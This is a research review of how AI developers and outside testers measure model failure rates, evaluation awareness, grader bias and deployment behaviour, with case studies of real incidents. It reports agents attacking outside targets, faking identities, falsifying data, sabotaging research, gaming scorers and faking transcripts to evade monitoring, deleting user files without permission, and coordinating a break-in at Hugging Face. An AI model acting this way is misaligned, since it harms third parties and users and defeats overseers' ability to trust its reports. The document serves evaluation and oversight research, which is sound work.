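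For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 works 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 works 1% of the time. The quantity −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst in 10,000 should work about 5% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. A tester who had run each of the first 1,000 prompts once might well have seen no failures at all.

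Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and an underestimate gives a developer false comfort. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

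They also generated 100,000 sets of background instructions, like those companies write to adapt a model to a job, and forecast how often these would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points on questions where no instructions in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

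An estimate within a factor of ten is rough, but it is much better than knowing only that nothing went wrong. However, the evidence comes from easy conditions. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time. They were right in 75% of cases. For an agent whose runs last hours, sampling each scenario hundreds of times would be very expensive.

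Jones and colleagues also drew the small sample and the large one from the same source. They point out that real attackers adapt their prompts to the model and that users find new uses for it. Like the rule of three, their method therefore helps a tester to generalise from a few situations to many more of the same kind, but not to situations of a different kind.

### Two tests of attacks outside the assignment

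Astra's failure rate varied greatly with the kind of situation. Even if its zero failures on the planted targets came from 500 runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% for situations of that kind. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra different hacking exercises, the model attacked targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%.

AISI built its test after an accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. In such tests, AISI gives models access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters. Some of the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software the target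 relies on.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the new test, which is entirely simulated. AISI wrote 100 scenarios in which a model has a difficult security exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other models make up the result of every command, usually with Anthropic's Opus 5 directing the simulation. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each time, and switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of what the model did.

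Astra wrote malicious code and submitted it to open-source projects unrelated to the exercise. It created fake identities to deceive the projects' developers, and made useful contributions first so that they would trust it. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of these cases, it had noted in its reasoning that the replies were automated.

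When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number of runs with attacks fell from 60 in 499 to 2 in 500. Such a large drop after a small change of wording suggests that Astra mostly stays within explicit limits. But the wording can't explain the whole gap between AISI's result and OpenAI's, because OpenAI's planted-target test was also designed around a limit that the model should understand without being told. AISI's scenarios also offered a whole simulated internet to attack, whereas OpenAI had planted two services. And they included the automated messages that keep an agent going when a conversation gets too long. Similar messages had played a part in AISI's real incident.

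The two tests also differ on which model is safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's test, Sol did far worse than Astra. Comparisons between models are usually more reliable than absolute rates, but this one reversed between two tests of much the same fault.

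The headline rate had also changed by the time AISI published its own report on 28 September. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure more than twice the 12% in OpenAI's card. Each figure comes from hundreds of runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The cause is presumably a change in the test, in what AISI counted, or in the version of the model.

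AISI attaches a serious caveat to these results. In its reasoning, Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has rightly concluded that the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI had not settled whether this was the case when OpenAI published the card. A model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is still dangerous if it is often wrong. In the July incident, Mythos 5 referred to the real people it was attacking as "personas", and according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a core hypothesis is that it took them for simulated characters and therefore fair game.

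AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research when given the chance, and found no sabotage. It warns that both sets of tests cover a small range of behaviour, so this result has the same weakness as OpenAI's.

On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the clean results together with the failures that remain, the signs that Astra recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also added a note beside the planted-target result that a rate of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. These additions are correct, but the card's opening summary still describes Astra as stronger than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. AISI's comparison of the two models is direct evidence against that as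 a general claim.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably in a test. It threatens the validity of every behaviour test in a system card, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could get excellent results and then behave differently with customers.

Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having another model read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and counting the runs that mention a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, did this for Astra in six simulated environments. At the second-highest reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples included a statement that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

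In one of Apollo's settings, Astra had to label data for a research project on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or held back corrections. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

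Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned, because it had only three days for testing and Astra mentioned tests too often. Astra was a large improvement on Sol, but Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning, so it could not check whether Astra was more honest or just better at recognising the setting. Running another 100,000 simulations would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not show which explanation was right.

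A model can also mention that it might be in a test without acting on that suspicion. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work, and "oversight gaming" for cases in which this reasoning seems to lead the model to behave in a way that undermines the result. In the planted-target test, Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the exercise was impossible on purpose, while Sol also reasoned about the planted systems. This is some evidence that Astra's result of zero didn't come from recognising that the targets were planted. But the model that classifies these cases has only the written reasoning as evidence, and OpenAI accepts that it can't establish what caused the behaviour.

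A model that suspects a test can behave worse as well as better, since it may be careless in what it takes for a toy environment. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each of 12 models 20 times through a scenario in which an AI research agent objects to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs, and its output mentioned that it might be in a test more often than any other model's.

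Ten of the other models never secretly sabotaged the work, but each had only 20 runs, so the 95% interval for each model's rate reaches 16%. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and adjusting it. They warn that a low rate for another model may mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario that would have led it to secretly sabotage the work.

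One way to address test awareness is to exclude the runs in which a model mentions a test and see whether the result holds in the rest. OpenAI did this when it replayed past coding tasks with Astra and Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer in tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, too few runs to show a difference.

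These checks make it less likely that stated suspicion explains the results, but they can't rule out suspicion that a model leaves out of its reasoning. That possibility is hard to dismiss for Astra. OpenAI reports in its card that, compared with Sol, Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, includes less incriminating information there, and can do harder tasks with no written reasoning.

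Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. When AISI had Claude Opus 4.8 sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, the model was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. When it wasn't asked, Opus 4.8 mentioned being in a test in 26.3% of runs in one of AISI's sabotage tests and in only 1.2% of runs in another. A model that rarely mentions being tested can therefore still be good at telling tests from real use.

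A more ambitious reply is to examine the numerical activity inside the model as it works. During the training of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that in about 0.1% of episodes the model speculated in writing about how to please a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Using a tool that translates internal activity into words, Anthropic found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes. In about 0.5%, the signs pointed to exploiting the grader, although some of those cases were harmless. Anthropic regards these figures as preliminary and says the 5% may be too low.

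Researchers can also intervene on these signals. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns associated with evaluation awareness, Opus 4.8 became moderately more willing to help with misuse, deceive without prompting and leave out important information. This is worrying because it suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But suppressing one of the meaningless patterns that Anthropic used as a control reduced talk of testing by about as much, so some of the change in behaviour may come from disturbing the model's workings in any way. Internal signals are the best available way to address silent awareness, but they are not yet precise enough to correct a published failure rate.

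A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, and its low score would then understate what it can do.

### Changing the software around the model

A test result can fail to carry over to a product even when the model does not detect the test. Testers often send a question straight to a model and grade the reply, but many products run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that breaks up tasks, passes messages between copies of the model and combines their answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much scaffolds change results, using six leading models, three scaffolds and four sets of questions, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy. The preregistered study scored 60,112 answers.

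Two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points on average. In one, the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and in the other, several copies of the model work together. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies and merges their answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

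The effect arose because most of the questions were multiple choice and splitting them up usually removed the answer options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. When Gringras gave every copy the whole question in a follow-up experiment, the effect almost disappeared. On open-ended questions, models gave 837 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 through this scaffold, compared with 843 when they received the questions directly.

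Question format affected scores more than most of the scaffolds did. Removing the answer options raised scores by 4.8 points on the bias questions and 19.6 points on sycophancy. One model went from 90% to 99% on bias, which cuts its apparent failure rate from 10% to 1%. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a model grader marked the open ones, so the difference can't be attributed to format alone, and Gringras doesn't conclude that the model is less biased in open conversation. A published failure rate of 1% could still become 10% when someone else tests the same model on the same questions with a different procedure.

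Averages also hid large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company using map-reduce would therefore learn little from the average effect of scaffolds, and should test the combination of model and software it plans to use.

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test, and calls for an independent team to repeat the work. The main finding about map-reduce held when Gringras left Opus out. The study covers fairly mild faults and mostly short questions, so its effect sizes may not apply to agents that break into computers or mislead their users. But in AISI's experience with Astra, a few words about internet access reduced attacks from 12% to 0.4%, which suggests that agents can be at least as sensitive to their instructions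 as the models Gringras tested.

### Graders from the same family

A failure rate also depends on the grader, and developers often use their own models as graders. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had the previous model, Opus 4.7, summarise the training transcripts and score how well the new model followed the company's written principles. Both investigators in the automated audit were also Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards.

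Related models can share blind spots. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both learned that a certain evasive answer is acceptable, Opus 4.8 will give that answer and Opus 4.7, as the grader, will pass it. Adding more runs doesn't help, because the grader will miss the same failure every time. If a second grader comes from the same family, its agreement may show only that the two graders had similar training.

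Anthropic recognised that the scores might inherit the grader's biases, so it checked whether its graders gave better marks to work labelled as Claude's. It took the result as evidence that self-preference was not a large influence. This is a useful test of favouritism, but it can't detect a mistake that the grader shares with the model it grades, because changing the label wouldn't remove the mistake. Ulurmak and Kurban also warn that using models to evaluate models adds uncertainty unless someone checks the grades against human judgement or the outcome of the task.

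Outside testers reduce this problem but don't always remove it. AISI used an Anthropic model to direct most of its simulations of Astra, so the investigator and the target came from different companies. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to grade all 12 models in their sabotage scenario, including GPT-5.5 itself. Developers could check for shared blind spots with fairly little work by having people and another company's model regrade a random sample of the transcripts their own grader had passed.

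## Evidence from real use and from incidents

Checking the graders makes a failure rate more accurate, but the rate still describes situations that a tester invented. Developers also have records of what their models did for customers and staff. Some of these records are now used in system cards, while others become known only after something goes wrong.

### Replaying past work with a new model

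In a deployment simulation, a developer replays real past tasks with a new model to estimate how it will behave in use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. It removed the agent's final turn from each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. A turn can include many actions, such as running commands and editing files.

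Running an unreleased model on live company systems could cause the harms that OpenAI wanted to forecast, so another model simulated the tools' responses. To help with this, it could run code in a reconstructed copy of the user's files. A monitor model then graded each new turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

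Sol received 73 flags at level 3 (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). Neither received any at a higher level. Flags at levels 1 and 2, for faults such as overstating success, fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

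The drop in serious flags is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. Grading errors are a bigger worry when failures are this rare. If the monitor wrongly flagged one task in 5,000, about 11 of Astra's 34 flags would be false alarms. The monitor also judged behaviour from the model's chain of thought, and Astra puts less incriminating information there than Sol does, which could account for part of the improvement.

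To check realism, OpenAI showed Sol the original and simulated versions of each run and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time; with a perfect simulation, it would do so 50% of the time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI made its simulations this realistic. In the paper's experiments, the judge mistook a bare simulator's output for the real run only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original transcript, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

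A simulation that usually passes this check can still trigger evaluation awareness in the model being tested. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative because several models had produced the original work. But the judge was comparing finished transcripts, and Astra's evaluation awareness is more relevant to how it acted.

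OpenAI also warns that the result doesn't directly measure safety for outside users, whose tasks differ from its staff's. The sample doesn't include, for example, people who give an agent full access to a home computer with no backups.

### Checking the forecasts

After release, a developer can compare a simulation's forecast with what happened, which is rarely possible with an invented test. Williams and colleagues did this for ChatGPT, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release.

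The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of one category of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from the simulation had the right direction in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which is about what guessing would achieve.

Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates barely changed, and the simulation did better on those that changed a lot. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute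 most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Replayed chats solved much of the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed chats as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

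Replaying old conversations can't reveal failures that occur only in situations those conversations don't include, and it can easily miss very rare ones. By the rule of three, Astra's clean record at level 4 rules out only rates above about one in 18,000 tasks of the same kind. People also give a more capable model new kinds of work, which don't appear in any archive of requests to its predecessor.

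The forecasts are also less useful if nobody checks them. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates because it had changed its software in the meantime. It did report one encouraging check on programming agents. The simulation predicted that Sol would commit level 3 violations more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of staff already using Sol showed an increase of similar size.

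Outsiders could run less accurate versions of these simulations using public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. An auditor could use the same conversations to compare models from several companies, though the researchers tested the method only on OpenAI's models.

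### Complaints, monitoring and published failures

System cards contain several other kinds of evidence from real use, each drawn from a selected set of cases. To test factual accuracy, OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users reported an error and has newer models answer the same questions. It measures how often a model makes any mistake and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra did better than Sol on both measures.

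People report only the errors they notice. A wrong date for a football match is easy to spot, but few patients would recognise a plausible but wrong drug dose, so the most dangerous errors may be the least likely to be reported. Reported errors can also make a new model look better than it is. If an old model gets a question right half the time, a user may see one of its wrong answers, but even the old model would probably avoid half of such errors on a second try. To compare the models fairly, evaluators have to rerun both on questions that were not chosen because either model had failed them.

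Monitoring staff use doesn't depend on complaints. OpenAI now monitors everything Astra does with tools inside the company, including during training and testing, and the monitoring system can alert people who can stop the work. But staff are unusual users. They often run models at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects made Sol more persistent and so more likely to overstep. They are also less likely than the public to attempt fraud, and better at noticing when an agent has done something foolish. The rate measured among staff could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among customers, depending on the fault.

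Cards also describe a few failures from staff work. In one from Sol's card, a user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers) numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it cleaned up numbers 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and later admitted that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. In another, it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. Such examples make a fault much clearer than a severity score does, but they can't show how common it is, because the monitor selected the cases and the company chose which to print.

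When a failure becomes public, outsiders can compare it with the evidence the developer had beforehand. To do this, they need to know what testing found, what then happened in use, and what the developer changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was so sycophantic that it endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

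According to that account, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people in a trial with a small share of real users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update because the evaluation and trial results were good. Researchers had been measuring sycophancy since at least 2022, so methods for testing it already existed.

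OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked helpful. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, so this signal pushed the model towards flattery. The trial with users had a similar bias because it also measured what people liked, so OpenAI's evidence from real use before the release was misleading.

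Deployment simulation might have produced flattering replies to ordinary chats before any customer saw them. But someone would still have had to recognise flattery as a fault, either by already tracking it or by noticing it while looking for new behaviours. Williams and colleagues report only one retrospective success for the second approach, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Sycophancy tests make a repeat of this failure less likely, but being willing to delay a release over an expert's impression matters more for unfamiliar faults. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows through on that commitment.

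### Lost files and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI described the kind of behaviour seen in Sol's deletions before the public encountered it. When only customers approved by the White House could use the model, OpenAI warned in a preview card that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. Mowshowitz identified this tendency as a practical concern in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, before he had access to the model. OpenAI repeated the warning in the full card on 9 July 2026, when it released Sol more widely, and advised people to supervise the model's programming work.

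Reports of lost data followed within days. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes several. Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, said that Sol had damaged a live database, and posted a screenshot in which the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Matt Shumer, an investor who had given the agent full access to his Mac, said that Sol had erased almost all the files on it. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, also notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks.

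These accounts rest largely on what users said and posted, but they closely resemble the virtual-machine case in the card. The card's scripted test of the same danger, in which a model has to finish a programming task without overwriting someone else's changes, had been more reassuring. OpenAI reported that Sol remained strong on this test, only slightly behind GPT-5.5. The company had added cautious instructions to get good results from earlier models, but relied on training instead for GPT-5.6. Evidence from staff use was a better guide than the scripted test to what customers would see.

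The warning was accurate but easy to underestimate. OpenAI stressed that the absolute rates of such behaviour were low. It later measured a rate of serious flags for Sol on staff tasks that would produce about 1,350 such flags in a million similar tasks. Most would not involve lost files, but some of the people affected would have no backup. Anyone deciding how much access to give an agent needs to know the worst plausible damage as well as the rate.

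In OpenAI's later tests, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases without the confirmation policy and in none with it. Astra took none even without the policy. That improvement may have had nothing to do with the complaints, because OpenAI had already said in Sol's card that overreach was a major focus of its research. The tests covered office and browser work, not programming, so Sol's zero rate with the policy does not rule out incidents such as a customer losing a database.

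### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in while it was releasing Sol. Of the two models that took part, an unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity and Sol for roughly 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra was not involved. That is true of the attack on Hugging Face, but in a related episode on 19 July, a different model from Astra's family found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems.

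By then, the public had a good deal of information about Sol and none about the model that led the attack. OpenAI never meant to release that research model, so it published no card for it. OpenAI had reported that Sol overreached and had strong hacking skills, but said that in tests the model had failed to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported another warning sign. Sol cheated so often that METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, could not give it a clean score. Sol scored 11.3 hours if METR counted the attempts where it cheated as failures and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes.

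OpenAI had seen much closer warnings in private. Its agents reached outside software through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that many of them shared. OpenAI says in its technical report that in May, agents in training began leaving each other notes there, and some used a flaw in it to reach the internet. A team at the company noticed some of this. Staff traced a 27 June security alert to agents taking the hacking test ExploitGym but decided not to stop the run. By early July the agents had taken over Artifactory and overloaded it. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

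METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs an incident among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, each supposedly isolated from the rest. On 8 July, one agent stuck on an impossible task set up a new message board by creating Artifactory folders with its messages in their names. Within hours, other agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its hidden flags, which let them produce the right answer to any task.

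The agents concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags. METR believes OpenAI had not switched on any such check, in which case the agents could have just submitted the flags. Instead, they organised research into how to fool the scorer. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. They also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found small trials of this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

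The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 1,200 agents used the message board and some 700 joined the attack, mostly between 11 and 13 July. They used login details that people had accidentally made public, exploited flaws in Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator control of part of its systems. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

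OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to find solutions online, while METR concludes that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR based its view on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, which are strong evidence of what the agents wrote to themselves. However, its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

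OpenAI's technical report is more useful on causes, which METR had not agreed to investigate. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned full credit. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the research model.

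Much of this happened under conditions that customers never encounter. OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and in preliminary experiments the instructions and software from its commercial products cut attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use of ChatGPT, but much stronger evidence about the risks inside an AI company, where staff test powerful models without the usual protections. A system card written for customers can omit those risks.

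The incident also exposed a limit of testing agents one at a time. A Sol agent ran its own code on a Hugging Face server by reproducing a method that another agent had found. Sol may well be unable to complete such an attack alone, as claimed, but other agents had already done the hardest part.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, isolated its test systems more strictly and began requiring alignment tests before staff could use new models. It also built the planted-target test, in which Astra did much better than Sol. That test involves only one agent, so OpenAI also measured how agents respond to one another. While working on the planted-target problems, Sol speculated about contacting other agents in 43% of a sample of runs, and Astra did so in fewer than 4%. On a simulated message board full of improper instructions, Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra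 never did.

These tests cover part of the gap that the incident revealed. OpenAI acknowledges that none of them measures unplanned contact between agents working for the same user, though it has already seen such contact in internal testing.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

An incident proves that a behaviour can occur but rarely shows how often it does. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks people gave Sol when the complaints about lost files appeared, or how many losses went unreported. A well-known investor's missing files also attract more attention than a student's. The complaints therefore can't show whether Sol deletes files more often than a rival's model.

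Even the figures for Hugging Face are hard to turn into a useful rate. Seven hundred attackers among tens of thousands of agents would be a few per cent at most, but those agents did not act independently. One agent set up the message board, another found a way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds copied them. Without the first message there might have been no attack. Formulas for margins of error assume independent runs, so thousands of clean tests of isolated agents would be of little use for estimating the chance of a chain reaction like this one.

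Incidents are better at showing what a developer left out of its testing. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, and in July 2026 it had no adequate safeguard against agents that recruited one another. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from its own models after incidents in cybersecurity tests. But public failures give a one-sided picture of how well testing works, because they include the problems it missed and almost none of those it caught. If a developer finds a dangerous behaviour during training and removes it, the final model behaves normally and its card may never mention the episode.

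According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. The log could include problems that a company caught in time, as would have happened if staff had responded to the alert of 27 June by stopping the run. To show how often models misbehave, it would also have to record how much work they did without incident.

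## Social impacts: what developers report and what field studies measure

A model can do harm while working as people want, and a log of misbehaviour would miss that harm. For example, a chatbot can answer every homework question correctly but leave a pupil less able to pass the exam. Even a well-behaved model uses electricity. Social-impact evaluations cover such effects, including bias, privacy loss, energy use and changes in work and learning. Developers can assess some of these before release, but others depend on who uses the model and how.

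### Effects of a model and effects of its use

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, list social impacts identified after workshops with experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. They separate impacts an evaluator can assess in a "base system", a model and its training data before anyone has chosen a use for them, from those that appear only among people and in society. The list for base systems has seven kinds of impact.

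Bias, sensitive content, unequal performance and privacy mostly concern what the model produces. Bias covers stereotypes and demeaning associations. Sensitive content includes hate speech, threats and violent or sexual material, though cultures differ on what belongs in this category. Unequal performance means a model works less well for some groups, for instance because it makes more mistakes in their language. The main privacy test is for memorisation, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data, such as phone numbers or medical records.

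Building and running a model has environmental, financial and labour impacts. The environmental impact covers energy use and carbon emissions. Financial cost limits who can afford to develop or use these models. It can also vary by language, since companies often charge by the token and a model may split the same sentence into more tokens in a language that is less common in its training data. The labour includes labelling training data and reviewing harmful material. An evaluator can ask what these workers earn, how much traumatic content they see and whether they get psychological support.

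Each of these impacts is hard to measure well. Tests for stereotypes can flag neutral facts, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in some population. Automatic toxicity scorers tend to flag harmless mentions of identity groups and miss coded insults. Comparing performance across combinations of language, age, sex and disability soon produces more groups than anyone could test, with very little data on the smaller ones. Researchers disagree on whether energy estimates should include the manufacture of the chips.

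The second part of the list has five broad headings: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Some subjects appear in both parts. Environmental effects, for example, include the electricity used in a training run, which is a fact about the model, and the strain on a town's water supply, which depends on where the company put its data centre. Labour includes a moderator's wages, which are part of the cost of building the model, and an illustrator's lost commissions, which come from how other people use it.

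*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers. For misinformation, evaluation at the capability layer measures how often a model states falsehoods. At the human interaction layer, researchers study whether people believe those falsehoods, which may depend on who the people are and whether the product labels its output as AI-generated. The systemic layer covers wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the news. The approach comes from safety engineering, where testing parts one by one works poorly for systems in which people and software interact freely.

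Most of the seven base-system impacts belong in the capability layer, while "people and society" covers the other two layers. The separate layer for human interaction is useful because researchers can run experiments there without measuring change in a whole society. But when Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected existing evaluations up to October 2023, they found few outside the capability layer. Coverage within that layer was also narrow. Of 83 evaluations of stereotyping and similar harms, 17% were about links between occupation and gender, the kind of bias that the GPT-3 paper had tested.

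### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how much developers and outsiders publish about the seven base-system impacts. Their search, which ended in October 2025, collected 186 first-party reports released with a model and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer tested its own models alongside someone else's.

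Sixteen volunteers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each kind of impact. A report got 0 if it gave no evaluation, 1 for a vague remark such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 if readers could properly understand how the developer did the test. The rule was looser for environmental impact and financial cost, where a report got 1 for naming the chips or the training time, because readers could use those details to make an estimate. Two people scored 390 of the items independently and gave the same score for 85.4% of them.

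The table shows how many of the 186 release reports scored above 0 on each impact. The last column counts third-party scores, so a study that tested ten models counts ten times.

| Impact | Release reports scoring above 0 | Third-party scores |
|---|---|---|
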